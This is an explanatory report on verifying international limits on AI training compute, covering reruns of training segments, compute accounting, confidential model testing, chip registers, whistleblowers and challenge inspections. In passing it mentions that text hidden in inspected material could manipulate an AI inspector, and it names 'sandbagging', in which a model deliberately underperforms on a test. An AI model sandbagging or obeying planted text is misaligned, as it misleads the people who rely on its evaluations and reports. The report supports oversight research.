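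A successful check shows that the company did the run it declared. Inspectors can then use the model's design and the quantity of training data to calculate whether the run stayed under a cap of 10^24 operations. The run also has to start from random weights or from a model the company has already declared, because otherwise earlier training would go uncounted. Because the company keeps its files, inspectors can check them again months later with better software, so a cheater would have to anticipate tests that don't exist yet.

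### Why honest reruns can differ

Two computers can run the same program on the same data and get slightly different answers because of rounding. For example, a chip that keeps only three significant digits can get two different answers when it adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it reaches 1,008 and rounds up to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but they split each sum among thousands of small circuits, and the order of addition depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the chip handles at once.

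These differences can grow. In training, each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so a tiny discrepancy carries forward. In a chatbot, a tiny discrepancy can change which of two almost equally likely words is chosen, and the rest of the answer then diverges.

Two sets of weights that differ in the last digit of a single number have completely different hashes, so a verifier that demanded identical hashes might accuse an honest company. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which deals with customers checking a commercial AI provider, uses hashes only to confirm that the stored data is unaltered, and accepts recomputed numbers that fall within a small tolerance. But a dishonest company could exploit that tolerance by hiding information in the small variations in an output, or by submitting a close result that came from something other than the declared work.

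Cankaya proposes reproducing the rounding as well. The company would record the type of chip, the exact weights, how it divided the work among chips, the software versions and the number of requests in each batch. During inference, only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so this requires little extra record-keeping. With this information, a different kind of computer can add the numbers in the original order and get exactly the same result. Cankaya has demonstrated this for a model with 4 billion weights, using software that still needs to become much more efficient. Cankaya reports in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* that, in an earlier series of experiments, reruns on identical hardware could identify the exact conditions behind a result, but considers it a weakness to rely on the suspect's own technology.

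Exact replay would make false accusations much less likely, but hardware faults could still cause mismatches. For example, a stray cosmic ray can flip a bit in an honest company's memory. The system overview calls for a step-by-step procedure, agreed in advance, to determine whether a mismatch came from error or malice, but it leaves its design to others.

### How many segments must inspectors rerun?

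Inspectors don't need to repeat the whole training run. Suppose 1% of the segments are false and each check recognises a false segment when it meets one. A single random check misses the deception 99% of the time. The chance that 300 checks all miss it is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the chance of finding at least one false segment is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%.

The number of checks inspectors need hardly depends on how long the run was, but it rises if they want to catch smaller violations. If only one segment in 1,000 is false, 300 checks have a 26% chance of finding a false segment, and inspectors need about 3,000 checks for a 95% chance.

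The result depends on every check working. If a check recognises only half of the false segments it meets, 300 checks find a 1% deception about 78% of the time. Honest segments can also fail. If one in 1,000 does so for a technical reason, 300 checks will produce at least one false alarm 26% of the time, and a company audited this way every month should expect about three or four false alarms a year.

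Dividing the training run into more segments reduces the computing the verifier must do but increases the storage the company needs, so negotiators would have to balance the two. With 10,000 segments, 300 checks repeat 3% of the training. For the declared run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP, this would take a trusted cluster of 100 H100s about eight days at 40% of top speed. With 100,000 segments, the same number of checks would take 19 hours. But the company must store a copy of the weights at the start of each segment. For a model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each, 10,000 copies take up 2 million gigabytes and 100,000 copies take up 20 million.

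Whether a 1% deception matters depends on the size of the site. One per cent of this training run is 9 × 10^21 FLOP, too little to train a forbidden model. But at a site with 10,000 busy H100s, 1% of the computation reaches 10^24 FLOP in about ten months. Larger sites therefore need more checks for the same protection.

Random checks might one day work without a guarded room, using zero-knowledge proofs. These show mathematically that a computation was done correctly, without revealing anything about the private data involved. Shavit considered such proofs too inefficient for large training runs, and they still take a lot of computing. In one experiment that Cankaya cites, a single Nvidia A100 chip took about 13 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed about 2,000 tokens (pieces of words) correctly. But even slow proofs are useful for checking a random sample of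 requests. Cankaya calculates that in a fleet of 200,000 chips serving a model of that size, 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If none failed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests broke the rules. Frontier models are much larger, however, and these proofs can't yet reproduce the exact rounding of AI chips.

### Accounting for the rest of the chips' time

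Reruns test only the work that a company has declared. To look for undeclared work, inspectors need accounts like those of a nuclear plant:

unexplained work = work the chips did − work the company declared.

They can estimate the total from power readings and other sensor data. Take 10,000 H100s running at 40% of top speed for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds. They perform

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.6 × 10^6 ≈ 10^25 FLOP.

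If the estimate is accurate to within 5%, about 5 × 10^23 FLOP could go unnoticed in a month, which is half of the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24. A run hidden inside the margin of error could reach the cap in two months, or in six days at a site with 100,000 H100s.

Inspectors would have to account for the work at the smaller site to within about 0.8% to rule out a secret 10^24 run over a whole year. But under a cap of 10^26, a 5% error at the same site would take 16 years to add up to a violation. Governments that set a lower cap therefore need more precise instruments. For this reason, Baker and colleagues think external devices are most suitable where a sizeable margin of error is tolerable. They expect this mainly in the early years of an agreement, before better algorithms make small amounts of compute more dangerous.

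Part of the error comes from not knowing how fast the declared work should have gone. Suppose the company reports 40% of top speed for a program that could have reached 45%. Over a month, the difference of five percentage points amounts to 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than the entire cap. The company's engineers may have written an inefficient program, or the chips may also have been doing something else. Baker and colleagues would look for declared work that seems unnecessarily slow or uses more electricity than it needs, and for unexpected patterns in the readings. They list predicting normal speed and power use among the unsolved research problems. Averaging over many months wouldn't remove this kind of error if the estimate is consistently too low.

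A secret training run needs memory to store its model, so the verifier can also check for one by filling a machine's spare memory with random numbers and asking for some of them back at unpredictable moments. A machine that has overwritten the numbers can't return them in time. Cankaya estimates that filling the working memory of a group of connected servers would take tens of minutes and filling their disks would take hours, during which customers would have to wait.

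*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes checking the data that leaves a data centre, because secret work is of little use if its results can't get out. All traffic would pass through the verifier's equipment, and the company would have to show that permitted computation predicts a randomly chosen output. The better the prediction, the less room the output has for results from other work. Cankaya thinks defenders could also hold hidden channels, such as radio signals, below a few thousand bits a second. At 1,000 bits a second, copying out a model with 100 billion weights would take about 50 years. A short research finding would take far less time, so this method protects better against secret model training than against secret AI research.

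Inspectors also need to check a site's non-AI work. Some of this is easy to check. For example, the output of cryptocurrency mining proves that the mining took place. For other work, Baker and colleagues suggest asking whether what an organisation claims to have done makes sense for that organisation. An AI company that said it had spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations would need to explain why.

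### Testing a model without taking its weights

Suppose the agreement also requires that a model score below some level on a test of knowledge useful for biological weapons. The developer won't give the verifier the model's weights. The verifier won't show the developer the questions, because the developer could train the model to answer them incorrectly.

Some chips have a feature called Confidential Computing, which is meant to let a verifier test a developer's model without either side revealing its data to the other. Both sides first read and approve a small program. The developer then supplies the model's weights and the verifier supplies the test questions, both in encrypted form, and only the approved program on a particular chip can decrypt them. The program runs the model on the questions, marks the answers and releases only "pass" or "fail", which is one bit of information from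 a model that may contain more than a trillion bits. A digital signature confirms that the result came from the approved program.

The test result means little if the developer submitted a less dangerous model than the one it uses. The verifier therefore compares the hash of the tested weights with the hash from the end of the declared training run. It also reruns random samples of customers' requests to confirm that the model serving the public has the same weights.

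The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology, using versions of Confidential Computing that were already available. The pilot is good evidence that willing partners can organise such a test. It is much weaker evidence that the test would work between hostile states, because Baker and colleagues expect skilled attackers to be able to break the current versions. They suggest repeating the test on separate chips that the verifier has secured. Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem, and an American system called CIVET was designed to analyse a warhead's radiation and show inspectors only whether the warhead passed.

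A fixed list of questions also limits what testers can discover. Good testers read the answers and follow up on anything odd, but every answer they read reveals more about the model. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI system could act as the inspector and have its memory wiped afterwards. Its developers would have to make sure that text hidden in the material it inspects can't manipulate the AI inspector.

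Secure equipment can't make a poor test informative. MIRI's *Summary* notes that in 2026 AI capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. One of the open problems Harack and colleagues list is "sandbagging", in which a model performs worse on a test than it could.

### How much of this works today?

| Component | What exists or has worked in a trial | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
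| Security features in chips | Commercial products, and the British pilot of confidential safety tests | Resistance to attack by a state |
| Network taps | Stock exchanges and telecoms companies use them routinely | A version that rival states would both accept, and practical taps for traffic between AI chips |
| Exact reruns | Inference on a model with 4 billion weights | Efficient software, and trials on frontier models |
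| Zero-knowledge proofs | Inference on a model with 13 billion weights | Much lower cost, and exact rounding |
| Power and activity readings | An AI inspector told training from inference in a demonstration | Reliability when someone is trying to mislead it |
| Memory checks | First experiments by Amodo | A method that lets the site keep working normally |
| Complete system | Designs on paper | A full prototype that outsiders have tried to break |

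Opinions differ on whether verification methods are ready, partly because people have different opponents in mind. In June 2025 the United Nations brief listed how compute is divided between training and inference among the facts that inspectors could verify immediately or in the near future. That is plausible for a company that wants to prove its honesty. The Institute for Progress (IFP), writing in 2026 about agreements between rivals, considers none of the main technologies mature. Harack and colleagues' forecast is more hopeful, but the scheme behind it would need purpose-built monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides had verified.

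Cankaya's system overview aims for a much faster approach, using equipment that engineers could add to existing data centres within weeks or months, mostly with parts already on the market. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept the equipment only if it costs less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, of the price of the hardware it monitors. Most of the parts have precedents. Deutsche Börse, for example, used 60 devices to record traffic on its exchange network in Frankfurt. But a stock exchange's recording devices don't have to withstand sabotage by the exchange's own government, and nobody has yet shown that the parts of Cankaya's system work together under attack.

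Verification research is as short of people as it is of prototypes. According to IFP, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification, even by an optimistic count. The cost of equipment is also a bottleneck, since a single advanced AI server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and a good cluster for experiments might cost tens of millions. Baker and colleagues identified $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of monitoring devices, and a further $2–10 million announced in 2025 for verification and related hardware.

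### A consortium and a test site

IFP proposes that the US government and industry set up an AI Verification Consortium, led jointly by companies and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body. The consortium would decide which facts about AI computing people need to verify and by when, pay technical teams, and give researchers shared hardware for building monitoring devices and trying to break them. IFP thinks philanthropists could start it alone, but that leading companies may not cooperate closely unless the government takes part.

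The most useful part of the plan may be a contest in which each team would receive a small cluster and sign mock agreements with the other teams about how to use it. Prizes would go to teams that broke an agreement without getting caught, and to teams that proved another had cheated. Estimates of how often a check would catch a violation now rest largely on reasoning about what a cheater might do. A contest would let researchers measure detection and false-alarm rates, at least for cheaters with the contestants' skills and budgets.

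The consortium would then coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre to show that taps, sensors, reruns and secure chips can work together on real frontier workloads at an acceptable cost. IFP expects this to take a series of pilot projects, in which American intelligence agencies and others would look for ways round the checks. It also wants DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to build working prototypes, as it did in the 1960s with Project Vela, which developed ways to check Soviet compliance with the partial test ban.

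IFP argues that without better tools, a government that wanted a reliable agreement would have to rely on large-scale inspections or shut data centres down. An agreement to "pace" AI development could then become a complete pause, because a pause is all anyone could check. The argument is reasonable, although supporters of a halt would not consider that outcome a failure.

An American test site might not persuade China, because a Chinese inspector has little reason to trust American agencies' report that they tried and failed to break a monitoring device. Baker and colleagues recommend simple devices with published designs that both sides examine and perhaps develop together. IFP would let other countries' AI institutes enter the contest. If Chinese engineers could attack the pilot data centre too, China would have more reason to believe the results, but each side would have to decide how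 many of its best attack methods to reveal.

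## How could undeclared chips and data centres be found?

Checks inside declared data centres do not detect undeclared ones. To find those, inspectors can look for the buildings from outside, or track AI chips from the factory and ask where any missing ones went.

### Looking for buildings

Large data centres are conspicuous. Commercial satellites can pick out objects less than a metre across, which may be enough to identify specialised cooling units or deliveries of equipment, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. Infrared cameras can detect the heat from thousands of chips even if the building looks like something else. Private groups can help too. The Open Nuclear Network used commercial images to reveal new tunnelling at China's Lop Nur nuclear test site.

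Electricity use gives a rough idea of a data centre's size. By Scher and Thiergart's figures, a site needs about 1.2 kilowatts for each H100, so 50,000 of them draw about 60 megawatts. An unexplained 60-megawatt site found in power-grid data could, if full of H100s, pass the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP in about 14 hours. Economists have similarly questioned China's growth figures, which sometimes rose faster than its energy use seemed to justify.

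But a building's heat and power use don't show what it is for. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that about 500 data centres worldwide could draw more than 10 megawatts in 2023, and that AI accounted for less than a fifth of data-centre electricity. Chips also do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year as they did the year before. After three years, computing that once needed 60 megawatts would need about 15, and the site would look much more like an ordinary data centre.

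Scher and Thiergart think searching for buildings may work if only sites with more than 50,000 chips matter. They wouldn't make it the main basis of an agreement between rival states.

### Why follow the chips?

They prefer chip tracking partly because a large training run can use several data centres at once, so the sites that matter may be too small to stand out. If a treaty made states open every medium-sized data centre, inspectors would also ask to enter buildings that run classified government networks, and most buildings they visited would contain no AI chips. Chips are closer to what the treaty limits, and they come from fewer than 20 fabrication plants.

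A serious weakness of tracking is that once a chip disappears from the records, it is very hard to find again, because from a distance it looks like any other computer equipment. Scher and Thiergart would therefore back up the register with satellites and power data.

### From the factory to the data centre

Inspectors would start with production records, mostly at TSMC, which makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips according to the United Nations brief. Other plants then do further work on the chips before they reach a data centre, so inspectors would need records from those plants too. Scher and Thiergart think monitoring critical equipment, such as ASML's lithography machines, could probably prevent secret chip production for years.

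The next step is registration. Each owner would report which chips it has and where they are. Scher and Thiergart consider this highly feasible and think it would take less than a year to set up. The verifier could then do a calculation much like the one for nuclear material:

missing chips = chips made − chips registered − chips scrapped.

Suppose factories made 5 million chips, the register lists 4.8 million and owners say they scrapped 150,000. The missing 50,000, or 1% of production, are either errors in the records or chips that somebody still has. Inspectors would also need to see scrapped chips destroyed, since otherwise they would have only the owners' word for the 150,000.

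Chip owners would have to report every sale or move. If buyers and sellers both had to report, a sale that appeared in only one set of records would prompt an inquiry. American export controls already produce some of this information. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes licences that require checks on who will finally receive a chip and how it will be used. The US think tank CNAS (2026) adds that an American testing facility had to examine the chips before export to confirm that they matched the licence application. According to a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, exporters must also look into a customer's business history, source of funds and ultimate owner.

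These rules are meant to control what China gets, and they give China no information about chips in the United States. A treaty register would need equally good records from both countries, in a form that each could check.

Physical counts are one such test. Inspectors would visit declared sites and look for a random sample of the registered chips. As with reruns of a training run, 300 checks would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip if 1% were missing. Cameras and exit controls could guard against removals between visits. Governments could start these measures immediately if they let inspectors in. Inspections would be easier with fewer sites, which is why the MIRI draft would gather chips in monitored facilities. *Article V Chip Consolidation*, a commentary on such a treaty, says that governments would not have to take ownership of the chips and that large data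 centres could stay where they are.

Chips could also report their own location. A server sends a chip a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a thousandth of a second. If the reply takes two thousandths of a second, the signal has covered at most 600 km there and back, so the chip is within 300 km of the server. Inspectors could therefore learn a chip's rough location without entering the building.

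This works only if the reply comes from the right chip. Each chip signs its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could make another chip answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would withstand a capable government's attempts to extract the key, and expect more secure chips to take at least two years. A separate tamper-proof device attached to each existing chip might take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. A rival would need to be sure that the device did nothing beyond location checks. In May 2025, members of both houses of the US Congress introduced bills that would require location checks on export-controlled chips, according to the Fudan centre.

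### Chips sold before tracking began

A register could cover nearly all new chips from its first day, but millions of older ones are already in use and nobody has kept a central record of them. Public estimates are indirect. Epoch AI takes Nvidia's revenue, estimates how much came from each type of chip, and divides by estimated prices. The results can be quite uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* puts Nvidia's A100 sales in the first quarter of 2022 at 147,645, with a range of about 113,000 to 191,000.

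Manufacturers' own sales records would be much better. A few large companies own most of the chips. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The US government could learn where most of it is by requiring reports from these five American companies. Chinese inspectors would then have to check those reports, and American inspectors would have to check those from Chinese companies.

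For the remaining 29%, investigators could use customs and bank records. A country that imports far more chips than its declared data centres need would have to explain the surplus. Banks already report suspicious payments to the US Treasury, and one such report in the early 2010s exposed an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of more than $100 million. These records are good evidence that a purchase took place, but they're much less useful for finding a chip that has changed hands twice since.

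Smuggled chips are harder still to find, because the legal records end with a customer who no longer has them. The US House Select Committee on the CCP found that Chinese buyers obtain advanced chips both legally and illegally, and also get round export controls by renting chips through the cloud. Rented chips stay in their registered building, although the register might not show who is using them, whereas smuggled chips could be anywhere. Their owners also have a good reason not to register them, since doing so would mean admitting the chips were obtained illegally. An AI agreement might therefore need an amnesty, which the US government would find hard to offer after years of trying to stop the trade.

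A register would also have to include Chinese production. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the US think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that Huawei's AI chips would provide only about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025, even if Huawei made twice as many as the highest public estimates. Leaving out even that much would be a large gap for a verifier that wants to account for almost everything.

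Chips made before tracking began would matter less as they wore out, which Epoch AI expects to take only about three to six years. Their share of the world's stock would also shrink as new chips were made. If the stock tripled every year, they would be a third of the total after one year, a ninth after two and about 1% after four, even if inspectors never found any of them. This growth wouldn't reduce the number of older chips, and it wouldn't happen under a halt on new chips.

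### What would 1.5% amount to?

Plan A reportedly aims to track 98.5% of chips. The figure comes from *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a short summary of Scott Alexander's post about the plan.

The Epoch AI article *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. If 1.5% of the chips sold were untracked, that would be

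0.015 × 20,000,000 = 300,000 H100-equivalents.

The Institute for Progress's *The H20 Problem* says that an order of 1.3 million chips was more than six times the size of Colossus, then the world's largest cluster, which implies that Colossus had roughly 200,000 chips. The biggest clusters have grown since then. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's fleet was 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million a year later. The untracked chips would equal almost 80% of OpenAI's 2024 fleet and 18% of its 2025 fleet.

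These numbers are probably already too low. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of chips tripled in 2025. If it tripled again in 2026, 1.5% of it would be 900,000 chips. In Plan A's scenario, compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033, and 1.5% would then exceed the world's entire stock at the end of 2025.

At the speed assumed earlier, a single owner running all 300,000 H100s together would reach 10^24 FLOP in a little over two hours and 10^26 in about ten days. The missing chips would be far less dangerous if they were broken, missing only because of old paperwork, or scattered among thousands of small firms than if one government held them all. The percentage doesn't distinguish between these cases, so a verifier should care more about who could be holding the missing chips than about reaching 98.5%.

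About 80 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in a year, and about 8,000 could perform 10^26. To rule out a secret year-long run by chip tracking alone, the verifier would have to account for all but 0.0004% of the 2025 stock under the 10^24 cap, or all but 0.04% under the 10^26 cap. The first is hopeless and the second looks very hard. Tracking can still keep a secret project small and slow, but finding one will probably depend on people.

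### Whistleblowers

An engineer who works at a secret data centre knows where it is and what it is for, which no one can establish by satellite. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes to be effective for a wide range of rules, including those on chip production.

The best-known reward scheme for whistleblowers is run by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays people who report financial violations between 10% and 30% of the resulting penalties. Merrill Lynch paid $415 million in 2016 after three whistleblowers revealed that it had misused customers' money, and the whistleblowers received $83 million. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* recommends similar rewards, along with anonymous reporting channels, legal help, job protection and cooperation between countries to protect whistleblowers.

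The last item is the difficult one. The commission has power over the banks it investigates and can pay rewards out of their fines. Under an AI treaty, the violator may be the whistleblower's own government, which controls the police and the border and could call the report treason. A channel that worked across borders would need a safe place to receive reports, money that didn't depend on collecting a fine, and probably asylum for the whistleblower and their family. Each party could also pass a law allowing people to report violations to the verifier. A government that intended to cheat might pass such a law and ignore it, but refusing to pass one would be some evidence of its intentions.

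How likely is anyone to come forward? If each person in a secret project has a chance q of reporting it in a given year, and people decide independently, the chance of at least one report from n people is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

| Chance that each person reports in a year | 100 people | 500 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 39% |

Nobody knows which row is closer to the truth. People also don't decide independently whether to speak out. A government would choose loyal staff and watch them all, so whatever keeps one person quiet may keep everyone quiet. The Soviet biological weapons programme had tens of thousands of workers, yet it ran for 14 years after the ban took effect before a senior scientist defected and described it. The record of exposed projects is also biased, because it leaves out those that stayed secret.

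### Interviews and intelligence

A government can stop its employees from contacting a foreign verifier, so *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests regular in-person interviews. If inspectors speak privately to everyone on a list, being interviewed doesn't mark anyone as an informer. Inspectors can also ask several people about the same ordinary facts, such as when a shipment of chips arrived and who installed it, and compare the answers with each other and with the register.

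Interviews mostly reach people at declared sites, but they can still produce leads to undeclared ones. If a dozen experienced chip engineers left a company in the same month and none of their former colleagues could say where they went, inspectors would want to know why. By themselves, inconsistent answers are weak evidence of concealment, since honest people may forget dates or contradict themselves when frightened. Consistent answers don't rule out concealment either, because staff may have rehearsed them.

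Intelligence agencies can look for secret data centres without the suspected state's permission. Scher and Thiergart propose that they do this by recruiting informants, intercepting messages and breaking into computer networks. If an agency finds evidence of a secret data centre, its government may have to reveal a source it wants to keep using to convince other countries. The accused state will say that the evidence is false, and it may be right. In 2003 the United States told the UN Security Council that Iraq had stocks of banned weapons, but after the invasion American inspectors found none.

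Agencies have good reason to hide both their methods and their failures, so outsiders can't calculate a success rate. The agencies can't calculate one either, because they don't know how many secret projects they missed.

### Sending inspectors to a suspected site

A challenge inspection can turn a suspicion into evidence that other countries can examine. Inspectors who found a hall of unregistered chips would have proof of a violation, whatever the chips were doing. If they found an ordinary warehouse, they would know only that this site held no unregistered chips on the day they visited.

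Inspections are scarce, so the quality of the leads matters. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 500 ordinary data centres of a suspicious size and two secret AI sites. Satellite analysts correctly flag a secret site 80% of the time and wrongly flag 5% of the ordinary ones. They would expect to produce

500 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.8 ≈ 27 suspects,

of which only one or two are real. With a quota of 18 visits a year, as under the New START treaty, inspectors would need about 18 months to visit them all. If power records, customs data or a whistleblower's report cut the list to five, they could visit every site within weeks. The verifier therefore gains most from sources that make different mistakes. A steelworks may look like a data centre to an infrared camera, but it has no reason to import AI chips.

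Inspectors also need access to the sites. In the comments on the forum post *An international AI slowdown is ready whenever politicians*, one participant suggested punishing states that refuse it. Another replied that inspectors would not know about a classified site, and that national-security agencies would resist. Chip tracking could partly get around this problem, because inspectors could notice that chips were missing without knowing which building they were in.

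### Training spread over many small sites

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) found that developers can evade a limit on cluster size alone by spreading training over small sites. This is notable partly because Rahman works at MIRI, whose own draft relies on such a limit (16 chips) to keep unmonitored clusters small.

Rahman proposes that owners register hardware above a memory limit as well as a speed limit. A chip's memory restricts the size of the model it can hold and train, and a rule based only on speed doesn't account for this. The change could be added to the MIRI draft without altering its cap on training.

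Chip tracking helps because spreading out the work makes it less efficient, so a violator needs more chips in total and more have to be missing from the register. If chips also reported their locations, it would be a warning sign if a large number stopped reporting at once.

Financial audits could help because hardware on this scale is expensive. Forensic accountants can ask why a company with no declared AI business is paying for it. As with customs data, an audit works best when the verifier can compare the findings with the chip register.

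Whistleblowing and ordinary intelligence work are more likely to expose an operation the longer it runs. As an illustration, a project with a 5% chance of exposure each month would have a 46% chance of being exposed within a year and a 71% chance within two. Nobody can give the real monthly figure, for the reasons above. A violator could finish sooner by using more chips and more sites, but these would create other opportunities for detection.

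Rahman concludes that chip registers, whistleblower programmes, challenge inspections and intelligence could together make such training detectable again. The calculations extrapolate well beyond published experiments, so the exact costs are uncertain, but Rahman considers the general finding robust.

However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that frontier training could stop being physically detectable within a decade if these training methods keep improving. It cites a sceptic, Mueller, who thinks that controlling AI compute would require total control over distributed computing in general, which he calls unrealistic at best. Plan A also assumes that untrackable compute will become feasible in about ten years, according to the summary that gives the 98.5% figure. A more immediate problem is that delaying a register increases the amount of older hardware it has to find. If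 the stock did triple in 2026, a register starting in 2027 would have about 60 million H100-equivalents to find, compared with 20 million if it had started a year earlier.

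## Why might verification fail even if the instruments work?

An AI agreement could fail even if engineers finish the network taps, sensors and secure computers, and inspectors can trace nearly every chip. Governments might refuse to allow the instruments, agree on a rule that doesn't address the danger, or do nothing when inspectors report a violation.

### What else inspectors would learn

States rarely agree to limit their weapons, even though arms races are expensive and a state could prove that it isn't arming by giving its rival unrestricted access. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the main obstacle is the other information inspections would reveal. A deal needs enough monitoring to deter cheating, but if inspections also expose military weaknesses, the inspecting state may do better by exploiting them than by keeping the deal. No deal is possible when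 deterring cheating requires more monitoring than the inspected state can safely allow.

In their Iraqi case, the government had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to bring down Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. To be sure that the programmes had ended, inspectors needed to enter the palaces where he lived and question the security office that protected him and had hidden the weapons. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003. Treating a refusal as a likely violation, as nuclear inspectors do and as Baker and colleagues suggest could be done for AI, can therefore go badly wrong.

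States may also resist inspections to hide weakness. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards. They failed to limit armies and air forces, partly because Britain opposed inspections that would show how low its stocks of war material had fallen. A government that is behind in AI may have similar reasons to stop a rival from counting its chips.

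Negotiators have sometimes worked around this problem. For the INF missile treaty, the United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", but US officials later realised they couldn't accept Soviet inspectors having the same access to American factories. They settled for monitoring a single Soviet missile factory, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of the legal ones. They knew this arrangement might miss some violations.

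Researchers have designed hashes, guarded rooms and pass-or-fail tests for data centres to try to do the same for AI. Harack and colleagues point out that a check that revealed only compliance would avoid the conflict altogether. Location checks fall well short of this. Inspectors want to confirm that every chip is where the register says it is, but an army that depends on its chips won't want to give a rival what amounts to a list of targets. Harack and colleagues describe hardware that would let a verifier monitor chips without learning exactly where they are. But inspectors couldn't then visit to check for tampering, so they would have to rely on the hardware's own defences. Baker and colleagues are less worried about targeting, since Washington and Moscow told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were.

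Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer at sites run by civilian firms in countries with a free press, because there are fewer secrets to find. This is encouraging for commercial AI data centres. It also suggests that the same inspection could be riskier for China than for the United States, and that a military data centre would be hard to open to inspectors in either country.

### A fixed limit loses force

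A cap on training weakens with time, however well inspectors enforce it, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. If algorithms improve by a factor of g each year, then after t years a run of 10^24 FLOP achieves what once took

10^24 × g^t FLOP.

The table shows the effect after three years. Its last column applies the same gain to the 16 H100s that the MIRI draft would let anyone keep without monitoring. At the start, those chips need about five years to perform 10^24 operations.

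| Yearly gain | What a 10^24 run is worth after three years | Time 16 H100s then need to match an original 10^24 run |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 × 10^24 FLOP | 7 months |
| 3 times | 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 67 days |
| 6 times | 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP | 8 days |
| 60 times | 2.2 × 10^29 FLOP | 12 minutes |

Published estimates span this whole range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) relies on a 2024 estimate of roughly twofold to sixfold progress a year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. Sixtyfold progress three years in a row is hard to believe, but even the rates in the middle rows would undo most of the draft's protection against small clusters.

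The estimates differ partly because progress is hard to measure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) separates the fall in compute needed for a given capability from the rise in capability at a given amount of compute. It also warns that carelessly comparing individual models could suggest a 5^12-fold gain in a year, or about 244 million-fold. A researcher would get this figure by seeing one model match another a month later with a fifth of the compute and assuming the same gain every month.

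Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on the scale of the training run. An earlier estimate put ten years of progress at 22,000-fold, or about 2.7 times a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that for runs of only 10^16 FLOP, the ten-year gain could be as little as 20-fold, or about 1.35 times a year. This offers little reassurance, because 10^16 FLOP is a hundred million times smaller than the MIRI cap. The same paper attributes 72% of the measured gains (on a logarithmic scale) at 2023 levels of compute to one change, the switch from an older design to the transformer. A cap could therefore work well for some time and then become much less effective all at once.

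Governments could keep lowering the cap, which Scher and colleagues would allow after their agreement takes effect. At a threefold yearly gain, the cap would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP within three years. The allowance of 16 unmonitored chips would have to shrink to less than one, so governments would have to monitor everyone who owns an AI chip.

The alternative is to slow the research itself. Barnett, who also co-wrote the MIRI draft, thinks some restrictions on research will be necessary for restraint to last more than a few months. But rules for human researchers would achieve much less if AI systems could do the research.

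Baker and colleagues doubt that governments can hold back a particular capability indefinitely. They would use verification to ensure that governments understand new capabilities and build defences before those capabilities spread. An eroding cap could still allow this if it lasted long enough, though nobody knows how long the defences would take to build.

Reliance on inference makes the erosion worse because a cap on training doesn't count the extra computation that can make a finished model more capable. Barnett notes that if dangerous performance requires a lot of this computation, only large sites may be able to supply it, which inspectors would already be watching.

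A dangerous model that can run on a few chips is a much harder problem for verification, even if training it takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips. Its developer could not prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy, because ordinary training leaves copies of the weights on many machines. From then on, inspectors would have to watch every cluster big enough to run the model.

### A verified rule may miss the danger

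Even if algorithms stopped improving, governments still couldn't say how dangerous a training run of 10^24 FLOP is, because the danger also depends on what the model can do. One developer might stay below the compute cap with a model that can provide detailed information about viruses, while another exceeds it with a model that only forecasts the weather. Inspectors applying the cap correctly would pass the first and fail the second.

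Rules based on test scores target the danger more directly, but Barnett concedes that tests often miss important abilities and that researchers struggle to translate a score into a level of risk. A model that answers exam questions about growing a pathogen might be little help to someone in a laboratory, and one that fails the exam might become useful once its owner connects it to the right tools. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that verifying AI systems designed to use outside tools remains underexplored.

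Baker and colleagues suggest cautious thresholds, which governments would review as understanding improves. But cautious thresholds forbid some harmless models, whose owners will lobby for exemptions. A review can also become a renegotiation, because each government will know which of its companies a new threshold would hurt.

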